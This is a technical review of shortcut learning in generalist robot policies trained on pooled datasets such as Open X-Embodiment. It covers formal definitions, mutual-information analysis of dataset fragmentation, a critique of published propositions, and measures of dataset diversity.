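# Shortcut learning in robot policies trained on pooled datasets: causes, diagnosis and remedies

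## What a shortcut is in a robot policy trained on pooled data

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. It takes a shortcut when it selects a task based on a feature of the scene, such as the background or camera angle, that accompanied the task in the training data but is irrelevant to what the robot should do. The instruction given to the robot then has little or no effect. Policies trained on recordings pooled from many laboratories are prone to this because each laboratory tends to record its own few tasks in its own few scenes.

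Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public pool of robot datasets. They ran the policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates the settings of two datasets in the pool, Bridge and RT-1. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, all three policies went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in RT-1.

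The words "spoon" and "towel" have no connection to a coke can. The most likely explanation is that the scene resembled RT-1's, and that in training such a scene had never come with an instruction about a spoon. Xing and colleagues offer the case as an illustration. They don't name the three policies or give the number of trials, and report only that the behaviour is consistent. *DISC* (2026) gives a similar example with Octo, an openly available policy. When told to put a white bowl to the right of a plate, Octo approached the microwave, which belongs to another task with a similar-looking scene.

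### How such policies learn, and from what

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. A person steers a robot through a task, and the recording stores the camera images and the person's command at each moment. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a mapping from the observation to the person's action, and at test time the robot executes the mapping's output. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) stress in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that the training procedure has no access to the reasons for the action. If two things in the image both predict the command, matching the command gives no reason to prefer the one the person was responding to.

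Roboticists traditionally trained a separate model for each application, each robot and sometimes each room. A generalist robot policy is one model trained to carry out many tasks, often on several robots, using camera images and usually a written instruction as input. The models that accompanied OXE, for example, output seven numbers at each step, for the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper.

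Many recent generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is built on a backbone, a pretrained vision-language model that has already learned to relate images to text. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the backbone processes the images and the instruction, and either the backbone or a separate network, the action expert, produces the movement. Researchers hope the backbone's language ability will carry over, so that changing the instruction changes what the arm does, but the example of the spoon and the coke can is a reason to check whether it does.

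Robot training data are scarce because somebody has to operate a robot for every demonstration. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) therefore pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in *Open X-Embodiment*, with 22 kinds of robot and more than one million episodes (an episode is one recorded run at a task). They knew that each dataset was narrow, but argued that the combined data would cover far more environments and robots than any single dataset. This partly worked, in that models trained on data from nine robot arms could outperform models trained only on data from the test setting.

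Pooling of this kind converts the recordings to a common format but does not change what they show. O'Neill and colleagues picked one camera view per dataset and resized the images, but they note that the views still differ substantially between datasets. A sub-dataset is the part of the pool that one group collected independently, with its own robots, scenes and tasks. Bridge and RT-1 are two examples. Xing and colleagues later measured how little each OXE sub-dataset varies and how little it overlaps with the others.

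### Why ordinary tests miss it

An in-distribution test draws its trials from the same conditions as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses conditions, or combinations of conditions, that were absent from training. The useful OOD test for shortcuts crosses the combinations seen in training. If training showed task A only from the left camera and task B only from the right, the experimenter tests the policy on task A from the right camera and task B from the left.

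Success on in-distribution tests cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer on them. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA on simulated tabletop tasks, once with the instructions and once with them hidden, and tested both versions on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation. The version with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the version without them in 44.6%. These results don't show whether the first version ignored its instructions, because the scene nearly determined the task and a model that ignored them could score almost as well.

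*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy still made nearly the same movement towards the salad dressing when the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" was replaced with a meaningless string of letters. An ordinary trial would have counted that movement as following the instruction, so a good score doesn't establish that the policy used the instruction.

### The formal definition

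Xing and colleagues treat an observation $x$ as the product of a number of underlying factors: the background, the type of object, its position, the robot arm, the instruction and so on. They sort these factors into two groups. The task-relevant factors, $u$, causally influence the correct action $y$. The task-irrelevant factors, $v$, are all the others. If $g$ is the process that generates observations, then $x = g(u, v)$, and the correct action depends on $u$ alone:

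$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid u).$$

A policy $\pi_\theta$ has learned a shortcut when its output also depends on $v$, that is, when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u).$$

In their simulated experiments, $u$ is the position of a bowl and the matching instruction, and $v$ is the camera viewpoint. The policy cannot discard the viewpoint, because it needs the camera angle to locate the bowl from the pixels. But under the definition, its action must stay the same when the viewpoint changes and the bowl's position and the instruction do not.

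Training can reward a shortcut only if $u$ and $v$ are statistically dependent in the training data, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$. To see why, ask how well one could guess the action from the irrelevant factors alone. Since $v$ has no influence of its own on the action, the answer runs through $u$:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid v) = \sum_u p(y \mid u)\, p_{\text{train}}(u \mid v).$$

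If the two are independent, $p_{\text{train}}(u \mid v)$ equals $p_{\text{train}}(u)$, so the sum is the same for every value of $v$ and knowing the viewpoint does not help predict the action. If they are dependent, the viewpoint carries information about the task, and therefore about the action.

Suppose a dataset holds 100 demonstrations of task A, all filmed from the left, and 100 of task B, all filmed from the right. A policy that selects the task by viewpoint would be right in all 200. If half the demonstrations of each task were filmed from each side, the same rule would be right in only 100, no better than chance. If 90 demonstrations of each task were filmed from its usual side and 10 from the other, the rule would be right in 180, and only the remaining 20 would contradict it.

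This argument applies to the distribution from which the demonstrations are drawn. A small sample can show some dependence by chance, even if the distribution has none. Dependence also makes a shortcut possible but not inevitable. In the first dataset, a policy that follows the instruction is also right in all 200 cases. It differs from the shortcut only on the crossed combinations, which the dataset doesn't include, so which rule a model learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

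The idea of shortcut learning predates generalist robot policies. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that work on tests resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. In one of its examples, which also involves pooled data, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. In imitation learning, de Haan and colleagues had already described a driving policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on, because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

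One kind of shortcut falls outside the division into $u$ and $v$. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six VLAs on simulated tasks in which the arm has to fetch a named object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three of the models went to the location from the scene's original task, much as in the coke can case. The other three responded to the new instruction, but mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training, even though it was elsewhere in this scene.

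Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. A policy that depends only on the instruction passes the formal test above, because the instruction is a task-relevant factor. The policy is still wrong, because it uses the object's name as a substitute for the object's position, which is also relevant. Pooling is most directly relevant to the scene shortcut, but an arm's response to new words doesn't show that the policy has located the object.

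### Shortcuts and competence failures

Taken literally, the formal definition is also too wide. A policy might pick up a bowl reliably when the camera faces the table, but close its gripper on empty air when the camera is off to one side. Its output changes with the viewpoint, so it depends on $v$ and meets the definition. But a robot using a shortcut competently does the wrong thing, whereas this is a competence failure, because the policy cannot act from the unfamiliar view.

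Gerigk and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly. They write $T$ for the task that the instruction specifies, $U$ for the visual information needed to execute it, $Z$ for an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ for the action. The intended policy is $\pi(A \mid U, T)$. The shortcut policy is $\pi(A \mid U, Z)$, where the cue replaces the instruction. Under this definition, the policy must still use $U$, and so still be able to perform a task. The definition also requires that $T$ and $Z$ share information in the training data.

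*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the shortcut, though in a policy fine-tuned for a particular task rather than one trained only on pooled data. The experiment changed only the name of the target fruit, for example from pear to peach, and left the fruit on the table as it was. In all ten episodes, the arm still reached for the original fruit with competent, directed movements. Ten episodes is a small sample, but these movements show that the policy could control the arm.

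Success rates alone do not separate the two faults. Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then tested them on crossed trials, in which each task was shown from the other's viewpoint. A policy's shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which it attempts the task that the cue suggests. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl's location when it first closed. The results below are for two of their models, π0 and the much smaller SmolVLA, averaged over three training runs with the largest difference in viewpoint.

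| Model | In-distribution success | OOD success | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Both models did poorly on OOD success, the share of trials completed under the unfamiliar combinations. But π0 went for the wrong bowl in almost every trial, while SmolVLA failed nine in ten trials without going for the wrong bowl.

Xing and colleagues distinguish the two by having people watch videos of the trials. An evaluator gives 1 if the policy clearly follows the misleading cue, 0.5 if the behaviour is ambiguous, and 0 if the policy tries to follow the instruction, even if it fails. The average of these scores is the shortcut degree. A policy can therefore score 0 on both shortcut degree and OOD success, and this happens in practice. As Xing and colleagues made their simulated training data more varied, or brought the two sub-datasets closer together,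 the shortcut faded before successful trials appeared.

Shortcuts and competence failures need different fixes. More demonstrations of the same pairings won't remove a shortcut, because they all fit the wrong rule as well as the right one. The dataset needs examples in which the cue no longer predicts the task, or training has to make the cue harder to exploit. A competence failure requires demonstrations from more viewpoints, or with objects in more positions, until the arm can do the task with the camera in its new position.

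In real policies, the two faults are not always easy to treat separately. Gerigk and colleagues also trained their models with a remedy for shortcuts they call task scrubbing, which makes the task harder to infer from the image. It raised the OOD success of π0 from 0% to 48% and that of SmolVLA from 10% to 73%, although SmolVLA had shown no shortcut. Perhaps the correlation had interfered with SmolVLA's choice of action without ever leading it to the wrong bowl. Whatever the reason, a shortcut rate of zero is not enough to show that the correlation in the training data did no harm.

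## How pooling separate datasets ties the task to the scene

Suppose one laboratory records a robot handling cups and bowls against a white wall, and another records a robot opening drawers and doors against a brick wall. Within each dataset the wall never changes, so it gives no information about the task. In the merged dataset, a policy can tell from the wall whether the task involves cups and bowls or drawers and doors. Pooling created this correlation, although neither laboratory made a mistake.

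### The mixture model

Xing and colleagues describe the pool as a mixture of $m$ sub-datasets. They treat $u$ and $v$ as single variables, for instance the object the robot should pick up and the camera viewpoint. They then assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent inside each sub-dataset, so that $p_i(u,v) = p_i(u)\,p_i(v)$, and that every sub-dataset makes up an equal share of the pool:

$$p(u,v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(u)\,p_i(v).$$

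If the sub-datasets differ in both factors, this sum generally does not equal $p(u)\,p(v)$, so $u$ and $v$ are dependent in the pool. The sub-dataset is their common cause, since the laboratory that collected the data determines both what is on the table and where the camera is.

Xing and colleagues consider the independence assumption approximately valid because each group collects its data under controlled conditions, but their appendix describes exceptions in OXE. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 data, people moving around the laboratory changed the background, and these changes coincided with switches between tasks. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. The model can still handle this case if each scene counts as its own sub-dataset, which makes $m$ larger. Language Table also falls into clusters, but only because of occasional lighting changes, which were unrelated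 to the task and so create no shortcut.

### Entropy and mutual information

Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the correlation with two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(u) = -\sum_u p(u)\log_2 p(u).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A variable with $n$ equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits, so one possible object gives 0 bits, two give 1, four give 2 and eight give 3. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. Two objects that appear 95% and 5% of the time give only 0.29 bits, because the more common object is nearly always the right guess.

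Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(u,v) = H(u) - H(u \mid v) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\log_2\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

Here $H(u \mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about $u$ that remains once $v$ is known. If eight objects are equally likely and the viewpoint narrows them to four, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Swapping $u$ and $v$ doesn't change the mutual information, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

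Normalised mutual information divides this amount by the average of the two entropies:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

It runs from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

### Two sub-datasets with nothing in common

Proposition 3.1 covers two sub-datasets that share no value of $u$ and no value of $v$. The sub-datasets in OXE nearly meet this condition for tasks. Xing and colleagues count 182,158 tasks, of which 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets have any task in common.

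Begin with the entropy of $u$ in the pool. An object that has probability $p_1(u)$ in the first sub-dataset has probability $p_1(u)/2$ in the pool, because half the pool comes from elsewhere. Since $-\log_2\!\big(p_1(u)/2\big) = -\log_2 p_1(u) + 1$, halving the probability adds exactly one bit. The same holds for objects in the second sub-dataset, and averaging over both gives

$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2} + 1,$$

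where $u_1$ and $u_2$ stand for the factor $u$ within each sub-dataset. The extra bit is the uncertainty about which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from. The formula for $H(v)$ is the same, with $v$ in place of $u$.

An object $u$ and a viewpoint $v$ that both belong to the first sub-dataset have joint probability $\tfrac12 p_1(u)\,p_1(v)$ in the pool. If they were independent in the pool, it would be $\tfrac12 p_1(u)\cdot\tfrac12 p_1(v)$, which is half as much. The ratio inside the logarithm in the mutual information is therefore 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same holds for the second sub-dataset. Pairs from different sub-datasets never occur, so they contribute nothing. Every demonstration in the pool therefore contributes one bit, and $I(u,v) = 1$.

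Write $C$ for the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, $H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$. This is the model's measure of diversity, meaning how much the factors vary within each sub-dataset. Then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

The table applies the formula to several cases in which all the objects and viewpoints of a sub-dataset are equally likely. The last column shows how often one could guess the object correctly from the viewpoint alone. The figures are this reference's own calculations.

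| Objects per sub-dataset | Viewpoints per sub-dataset | $C$ (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised | Correct guesses from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 16 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.33 | 6% |

### More than two sub-datasets

Pools such as OXE have many more than two parts. The derivation extends directly, though Xing and colleagues present only the case of two, and the results under this heading are this reference's own calculations. If $m$ sub-datasets have nothing in common, each object's probability falls by a factor of $m$ when they are pooled, which adds $\log_2 m$ bits to each entropy. The mutual information is also $\log_2 m$ bits. If $A$ is the average of $H(u_i)+H(v_i)$ over the sub-datasets, then

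$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\log_2 m}{2\log_2 m + A}.$$

Xing and colleagues analysed 27 OXE sub-datasets. If 27 sub-datasets each had four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints of their own, the mutual information between object and viewpoint would be 4.75 bits, and the normalised value would be about 0.70. Two such sub-datasets would give a normalised value of 0.33. For 27 sub-datasets to give 0.33, each would need 729 objects and 729 viewpoints of its own.

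Adding isolated sub-datasets therefore strengthens the correlation, even though the pool as a whole contains more objects and viewpoints. This supports Xing and colleagues' warning that more data of the same fragmented kind can make generalisation worse. It also shows why fragmentation within a sub-dataset matters. If a pool has ten tasks, five filmed from one viewpoint and five from another, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is 0.46. If the collectors instead film each task from its own viewpoint, the pool has ten viewpoints rather than two, but the normalised mutual information rises to 1 because each viewpoint now identifies a single task. When Xing and colleagues made such a change in simulation, OOD success fell to zero.

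The assumption of equal shares is easier to relax. If the sub-datasets are disjoint but differ in size, the mutual information is the entropy of their shares. For two sub-datasets with shares of 90% and 10%, it is 0.47 bits instead of 1, because guessing the larger sub-dataset without looking at the scene is already right 90% of the time. The viewpoint still determines which sub-dataset each demonstration comes from.

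### How good a proxy is normalised mutual information?

Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information as a proxy for the correlation that a policy could exploit, and conclude that a lack of diversity strengthens this correlation. But in the table, diversity lowers only the normalised figure, by increasing the denominator. The mutual information stays at 1 bit in every row, and the viewpoint always identifies the sub-dataset.

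The normalised figure still measures something useful about task diversity. With one object per sub-dataset, the viewpoint is enough to identify the task, whereas with four it only narrows the task to four possibilities. If all four objects are on the table, only the instruction can identify the task, so a policy that ignores it will often be wrong during training. The policy could still learn to use the viewpoint to pick the group of tasks and the instruction only to choose within that group. It would then make no mistakes on the training data but could fail on a crossed combination.

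Diversity in the scene can lower the normalised value without removing the shortcut. With one object and sixteen viewpoints per sub-dataset, the value is 0.33, the same as with four of each. Yet the viewpoint completely determines the object, so a policy could always be right using the viewpoint alone. The value is low only because the object does not determine the viewpoint, which is irrelevant to a policy that has to guess the task from the scene.

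A more direct measure for that purpose is $H(u \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the task that remains after one sees the scene. When the sub-datasets are disjoint, it equals the average task entropy within them. In the table, it is 0 bits when each sub-dataset has one object, regardless of the number of viewpoints, and 2 bits when each has four objects.

Xing and colleagues nevertheless found in controlled experiments that a wider range of viewpoints reduced shortcuts. The formula doesn't explain this result well, because the viewpoint still identified the task as long as the two ranges didn't overlap. One possible reason is that they widened each range around a fixed centre, which also narrowed the gap between the ranges. Another is that a rule covering many viewpoints may be harder to learn than a rule covering one.

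Anyone who computes the normalised figure from real data must also choose how finely to divide the factors. Camera angles are continuous, so they have to be sorted into bins before they can be counted. Suppose two disjoint sub-datasets each have four objects and viewpoints spread evenly over 20 degrees. With 5-degree bins, each sub-dataset has four viewpoints and the normalised figure is 0.33. With 1-degree bins, each has twenty viewpoints and the figure drops to 0.24, although the recordings are the same.

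Small samples, by contrast, inflate the figure. According to the documentation of DataEval, a software library for examining datasets, normalised mutual information is not adjusted for chance, so even randomly assigned labels generally score above zero. With few demonstrations and many fine categories, a value above zero may therefore be due to chance. One way to check is to shuffle the task labels among the demonstrations several times, recompute the figure each time, and see how far the original lies above the shuffled ones.

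### What happens when the sub-datasets overlap

Proposition 3.2 deals with two sub-datasets that may have objects or viewpoints in common. Let $U_{12}$ be the set of shared objects and $V_{12}$ the set of shared viewpoints. Xing and colleagues measure the overlap by adding up the probability that each sub-dataset gives to the shared values:

$$C_{\text{interleave}} = \sum_{u\in U_{12}}\big[p_1(u)+p_2(u)\big] + \sum_{v\in V_{12}}\big[p_1(v)+p_2(v)\big].$$

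This is 0 if nothing is shared and 4 if everything is. The proposition places an upper limit on the correlation:

$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{interleave}}}{C + 4 - C_{\text{interleave}}}.$$

With no overlap, the limit is the value from Proposition 3.1. With complete overlap, it is zero.

The proposition works if, for example, one sub-dataset shows objects A and C from the left, the other shows objects B and C from the right, and each object makes up half of its sub-dataset. Only object C is shared, so $C_{\text{interleave}} = 1$, and $C = 2$. The limit on normalised mutual information is 0.6. By this reference's calculation, the actual value is 0.4, compared with 1 if object C were absent.

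The proposition is not true in general, however. The proof in the preprint of Xing and colleagues' paper splits the mutual information into the part that comes from unshared values and the part that involves shared ones, and it sets the latter to zero. To do so, it puts the first sub-dataset's own probabilities where the pool's probabilities belong. Take a shared object $u$ and a viewpoint $v$ that occurs only in the first sub-dataset. In the pool, the ratio inside the logarithm is

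$$\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)} = \frac{2\,p_1(u)}{p_1(u)+p_2(u)}.$$

This equals 1, and its logarithm equals 0, only if the object is equally common in both sub-datasets. The rest of the proof holds if both sub-datasets give every shared value the same probability, but the proposition doesn't state that condition.

A counterexample, also constructed for this reference, shows how much the condition matters. Two sub-datasets, with 400 demonstrations each, contain the same two objects, A and B, and the same two viewpoints, left and right. In the first, 95% of the demonstrations involve A and 95% come from the left, with object and viewpoint independent. In the second, both proportions are 5%.

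| Combination | First sub-dataset | Second sub-dataset | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from the left | 361 | 1 | 362 |
| A from the right | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| B from the left | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| B from the right | 1 | 361 | 362 |

The datasets share everything, so $C_{\text{interleave}} = 4$ and the proposition gives a normalised mutual information of zero, but the actual value is about 0.55. A policy that went for A whenever it saw the scene from the left, and for B whenever it saw it from the right, would be right in 724 of the 800 demonstrations.

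Xing and colleagues argue that their result arises because shared factors make it impossible for a model to tell which sub-dataset a demonstration came from. This is true only if the shared values are about equally common in each sub-dataset. In the counterexample, a view from the left comes from the first sub-dataset 95% of the time, so a model can usually infer the source from the view. Small differences do little harm, since the normalised mutual information is only 0.02 when the proportions are 70:30 and 30:70. With 90:10 and 10:90, it is 0.32.

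A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, supplies a limit that holds whatever the proportions. Let $s$ stand for the sub-dataset. Since $u$ and $v$ are independent inside each sub-dataset, they are connected only through $s$, and therefore

$$I(u,v) \le \min\{I(u,s),\, I(v,s)\}.$$

The scene cannot provide more information about the task than it does about the sub-dataset. In the counterexample, the viewpoint provides 0.71 bits about the sub-dataset and 0.55 bits about the task, which is within this limit.

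This limit means that somebody assembling a dataset could prevent the viewpoint from revealing the task by having every laboratory use the same viewpoints in the same proportions. $I(v,s)$ would then be zero, and this would work even if the laboratories had no object in common. Proposition 3.2 does not capture this result. For two sub-datasets with one object each and the same even split between two viewpoints, it allows a value of up to 0.5, although the true value is 0. The guarantee holds only under the independence assumption and covers only the matched factor, so the laboratories could still differ in their backgrounds or robots.

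### Why the distance between sub-datasets might matter

In both propositions, two viewpoints are either the same or different, so cameras 5 degrees apart count as much as cameras 90 degrees apart. Xing and colleagues suspect that the distance matters too, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and because features that lie further apart have greater variance. In OXE, they found that instructions from different sub-datasets lie closer together than the images do, partly because many laboratories record the same kinds of skill, such as picking up an object and placing it. If distance matters, this difference would help explain why policies trained on OXE rely on the scene instead of the instruction.

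They support the idea with a very simple model, in which the policy receives $u$ and $v$ directly as numbers and outputs a weighted sum:

$$\pi(u,v) = \omega_1 u + \omega_2 v + b.$$

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared error. The first gradient for each weight is proportional to the covariance between its factor and the correct action $y$:

$$g_1 = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}y)(u-\mathbb{E}u)\big], \qquad g_2 = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}y)(v-\mathbb{E}v)\big].$$

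If the two sub-datasets are $t$ times as far apart in $v$ and nothing else changes, the covariance with $v$ is about $t$ times as large, so the weight on the irrelevant factor grows about $t$ times as fast.

A small example, calculated for this reference, shows how a model can fail on a crossed combination. The correct action is $-1$ in one sub-dataset and $+1$ in the other. The relevant factor $u$ is also $-1$ and $+1$, while the irrelevant factor $v$ is $-3$ and $+3$. Both factors predict the action perfectly, but the sub-datasets are three times as far apart in $v$. Gradient descent from zero ends with $\omega_1 = 0.1$ and $\omega_2 = 0.3$, which fits the training data exactly. When $u = +1$ and $v = -3$, the correct action is still $+1$, but the model outputs $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ because the irrelevant factor outweighs the relevant one. If $v$ had been $-1$ and $+1$ in training, the weights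 would have been equal, and the output for $u = +1$ and $v = -1$ would have been 0, halfway between the two actions.

The result depends heavily on the scale of the features. Dividing $v$ by 3 before training removes the effect, even though the cameras are as far apart as before, and neural networks usually rescale their internal features. The starting weights also matter. A pretrained backbone does not start from zero and may already respond more strongly to some differences than to others. Xing and colleagues trained at least two of their three policies with AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so largely cancels the difference between the gradients. With AdamW, both weights in the example above would end near 0.25. The crossed output would be about $-0.5$, which still follows the irrelevant factor, though less strongly.

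The distances in OXE were measured with separate networks for images and text, and need not match how far apart the same inputs lie inside a given policy. The linear model makes it plausible that distance in $v$ encourages shortcuts, but it therefore cannot predict the size of the effect. Xing and colleagues recommend keeping sub-datasets close together in their irrelevant factors while allowing slightly larger distances in the relevant ones. Only the linear model supports allowing larger distances in $u$, and this advice conflicts with their own experiments, in which bringing the object positions of the two sub-datasets closer together also reduced shortcuts.

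### What a policy loses by ignoring the instruction

The mixture model describes how much the scene reveals about the task. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive how much worse a policy does in training if it never uses the instruction. The short derivation follows their earlier analysis and does not require pooled data.

Write $a$ for the action, $\ell$ for the instruction and $o$ for the whole image, including both relevant and irrelevant factors. Standard training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o,\ell)$, and the lowest value it can reach is the conditional entropy $H(a \mid o,\ell)$. A policy that sees only the image can reach $H(a \mid o)$ at best. The difference is the mutual information between action and instruction, given the image, and mutual information is the same in both directions:

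$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o,\ell) = H(\ell \mid o) - H(\ell \mid o,a) \le H(\ell \mid o).$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction cannot be negative. If the image almost determines the instruction, $H(\ell \mid o)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Writing $L_{\text{full}}$ and $L_{\text{vision}}$ for the lowest losses with and without the instruction, one gets

$$L_{\text{full}} \le L_{\text{vision}} \le L_{\text{full}} + \varepsilon.$$

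A vision-only policy therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in training. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an image that shows a drawer very probably comes with an instruction to open or close it.

*LangForce* derives the same limit and adds a version based on Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid o,\ell) = p(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(\ell \mid a,o)}{p(\ell \mid o)}.$$

If the image already determines the instruction, knowing the action as well cannot make the instruction more predictable. The fraction is then close to 1, and the best policy that uses the instruction is nearly the same as the best policy that doesn't, at least on the training distribution.

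Combining the limit with the mixture model gives a firmer reason to include several tasks in each sub-dataset. Suppose the sub-datasets are disjoint and the image reveals which one a demonstration comes from, but nothing more about the task. Then $H(\ell \mid o)$ is the average entropy of the instructions within a sub-dataset. With one task per sub-dataset, this entropy is zero, and a policy can ignore the instruction without predicting actions any worse. With four equally likely tasks per sub-dataset, it is 2 bits, and ignoring the instruction can make the predictions much worse. Adding viewpoints while keeping one task per sub-dataset leaves the entropy at zero. This application of the limit to pooled data is original to this reference.

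The limit does not prove that training will find the vision-only policy. Xu and colleagues also assume that this policy is simpler, and that gradient descent therefore favours it when the part of the model that produces movements starts from random weights. Their remedy is to pretrain that part. *LangForce* claims that the vanishing mutual information theoretically prevents the model from learning to depend on the instruction. This claim is too strong, because a policy that uses the instruction is still among the best solutions.

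In the earlier analysis, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point to an imbalance in the data to explain why the image determines the instruction. A demonstration with $T$ frames contains $T$ images and $T$ actions but only one instruction, so they regard the images and actions as $T$ times as diverse as the language. But this ratio alone doesn't make the instruction predictable. If a laboratory recorded ten tasks from the same starting scene, each demonstration would still have one instruction for many frames, and nobody could guess that instruction from the first frame.

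*LangForce* separates the two explanations by training two models on LIBERO, one with instructions and one without. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks in four suites. In three suites, each scene has only one task. In the fourth, Goal, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so the robot might have to put the same bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
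|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All four suites have many frames per instruction, but hiding the instructions caused a severe drop in success only in Goal, to 9.8%. Each suite has ten tasks, so this is about what one would expect from a policy that performs the tasks competently but has to pick one at random. The effect of hiding the instructions depends on whether different tasks occur in the same scene.

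Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over frames, it can be small even when the instruction is essential. Consider episodes of 100 frames in which ten tasks look identical for the first five frames, after which the arm's movement reveals the task. The first five frames each leave 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction and the others leave none, so the average is only 0.17 bits. But the robot chooses its task in those first five frames. A vision-only policy could therefore have a training loss close to the best possible and still perform the wrong task nine times out of ten. It makes sense for a dataset audit to estimate $H(\ell \mid o)$ separately for the first frames.

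The evidence from real pooled data is less clear. *LangForce* also trained models with and without instructions on Bridge and the RT-1 data. The final action loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable, although the second is about 60% higher. They are not in bits, so one can't compare their difference directly with $\varepsilon$. When tested in SIMPLER, the model without instructions succeeded in almost no trials. *LangForce* takes this as its key evidence of a visual shortcut, but that model never received instructions, so its failure does not show that a model with access to them would ignore them. A baseline of the same design that did receive instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials on four Bridge tasks, so the instructions evidently made a large difference on those tasks, at least.

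## Measuring a pooled dataset before training

Calculating the normalised mutual information between task and scene requires labels for both, and large pools rarely have consistent labels for camera angle, background or lighting. Xing and colleagues avoided the need for such labels by comparing how similar images are to one another, and instructions to one another, within each sub-dataset and between sub-datasets.

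### The diversity and disparity scores

They studied OXE Magic Soup++, a selection of 27 OXE sub-datasets that several teams have used to train generalist policies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the first camera image and the instruction from each episode. Xing and colleagues leave out later images because they usually differ little from the first.
2. Feed the image to DINOv2 and SigLIP, two pretrained vision networks, and join their outputs into one list of numbers, a feature vector. Similar images have similar vectors.
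3. Feed the instruction to CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to get a feature vector for the text.
4. Scale the vectors to length 1 and compute both scores, once for images and once for text.

Diversity describes a single sub-dataset $D_i$. If $z$ and $z'$ are the feature vectors of two episodes drawn at random from it, then

$$S_{\text{diversity}}(D_i) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}\big]}.$$

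The exponential measures similarity. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The score is the reciprocal of the average similarity, so it is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they become less similar.

Disparity describes the whole pool of $m$ sub-datasets, and compares episodes from different ones:

$$S_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_i,\,z'\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}\big]}.$$

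The temperature $t$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Vectors of length 1 have squared distances between 0 and 4. Similarity drops to one half at a squared distance of 0.69 when $t=1$ and 0.035 when $t=20$, so at $t=20$ only near-duplicates count as similar.

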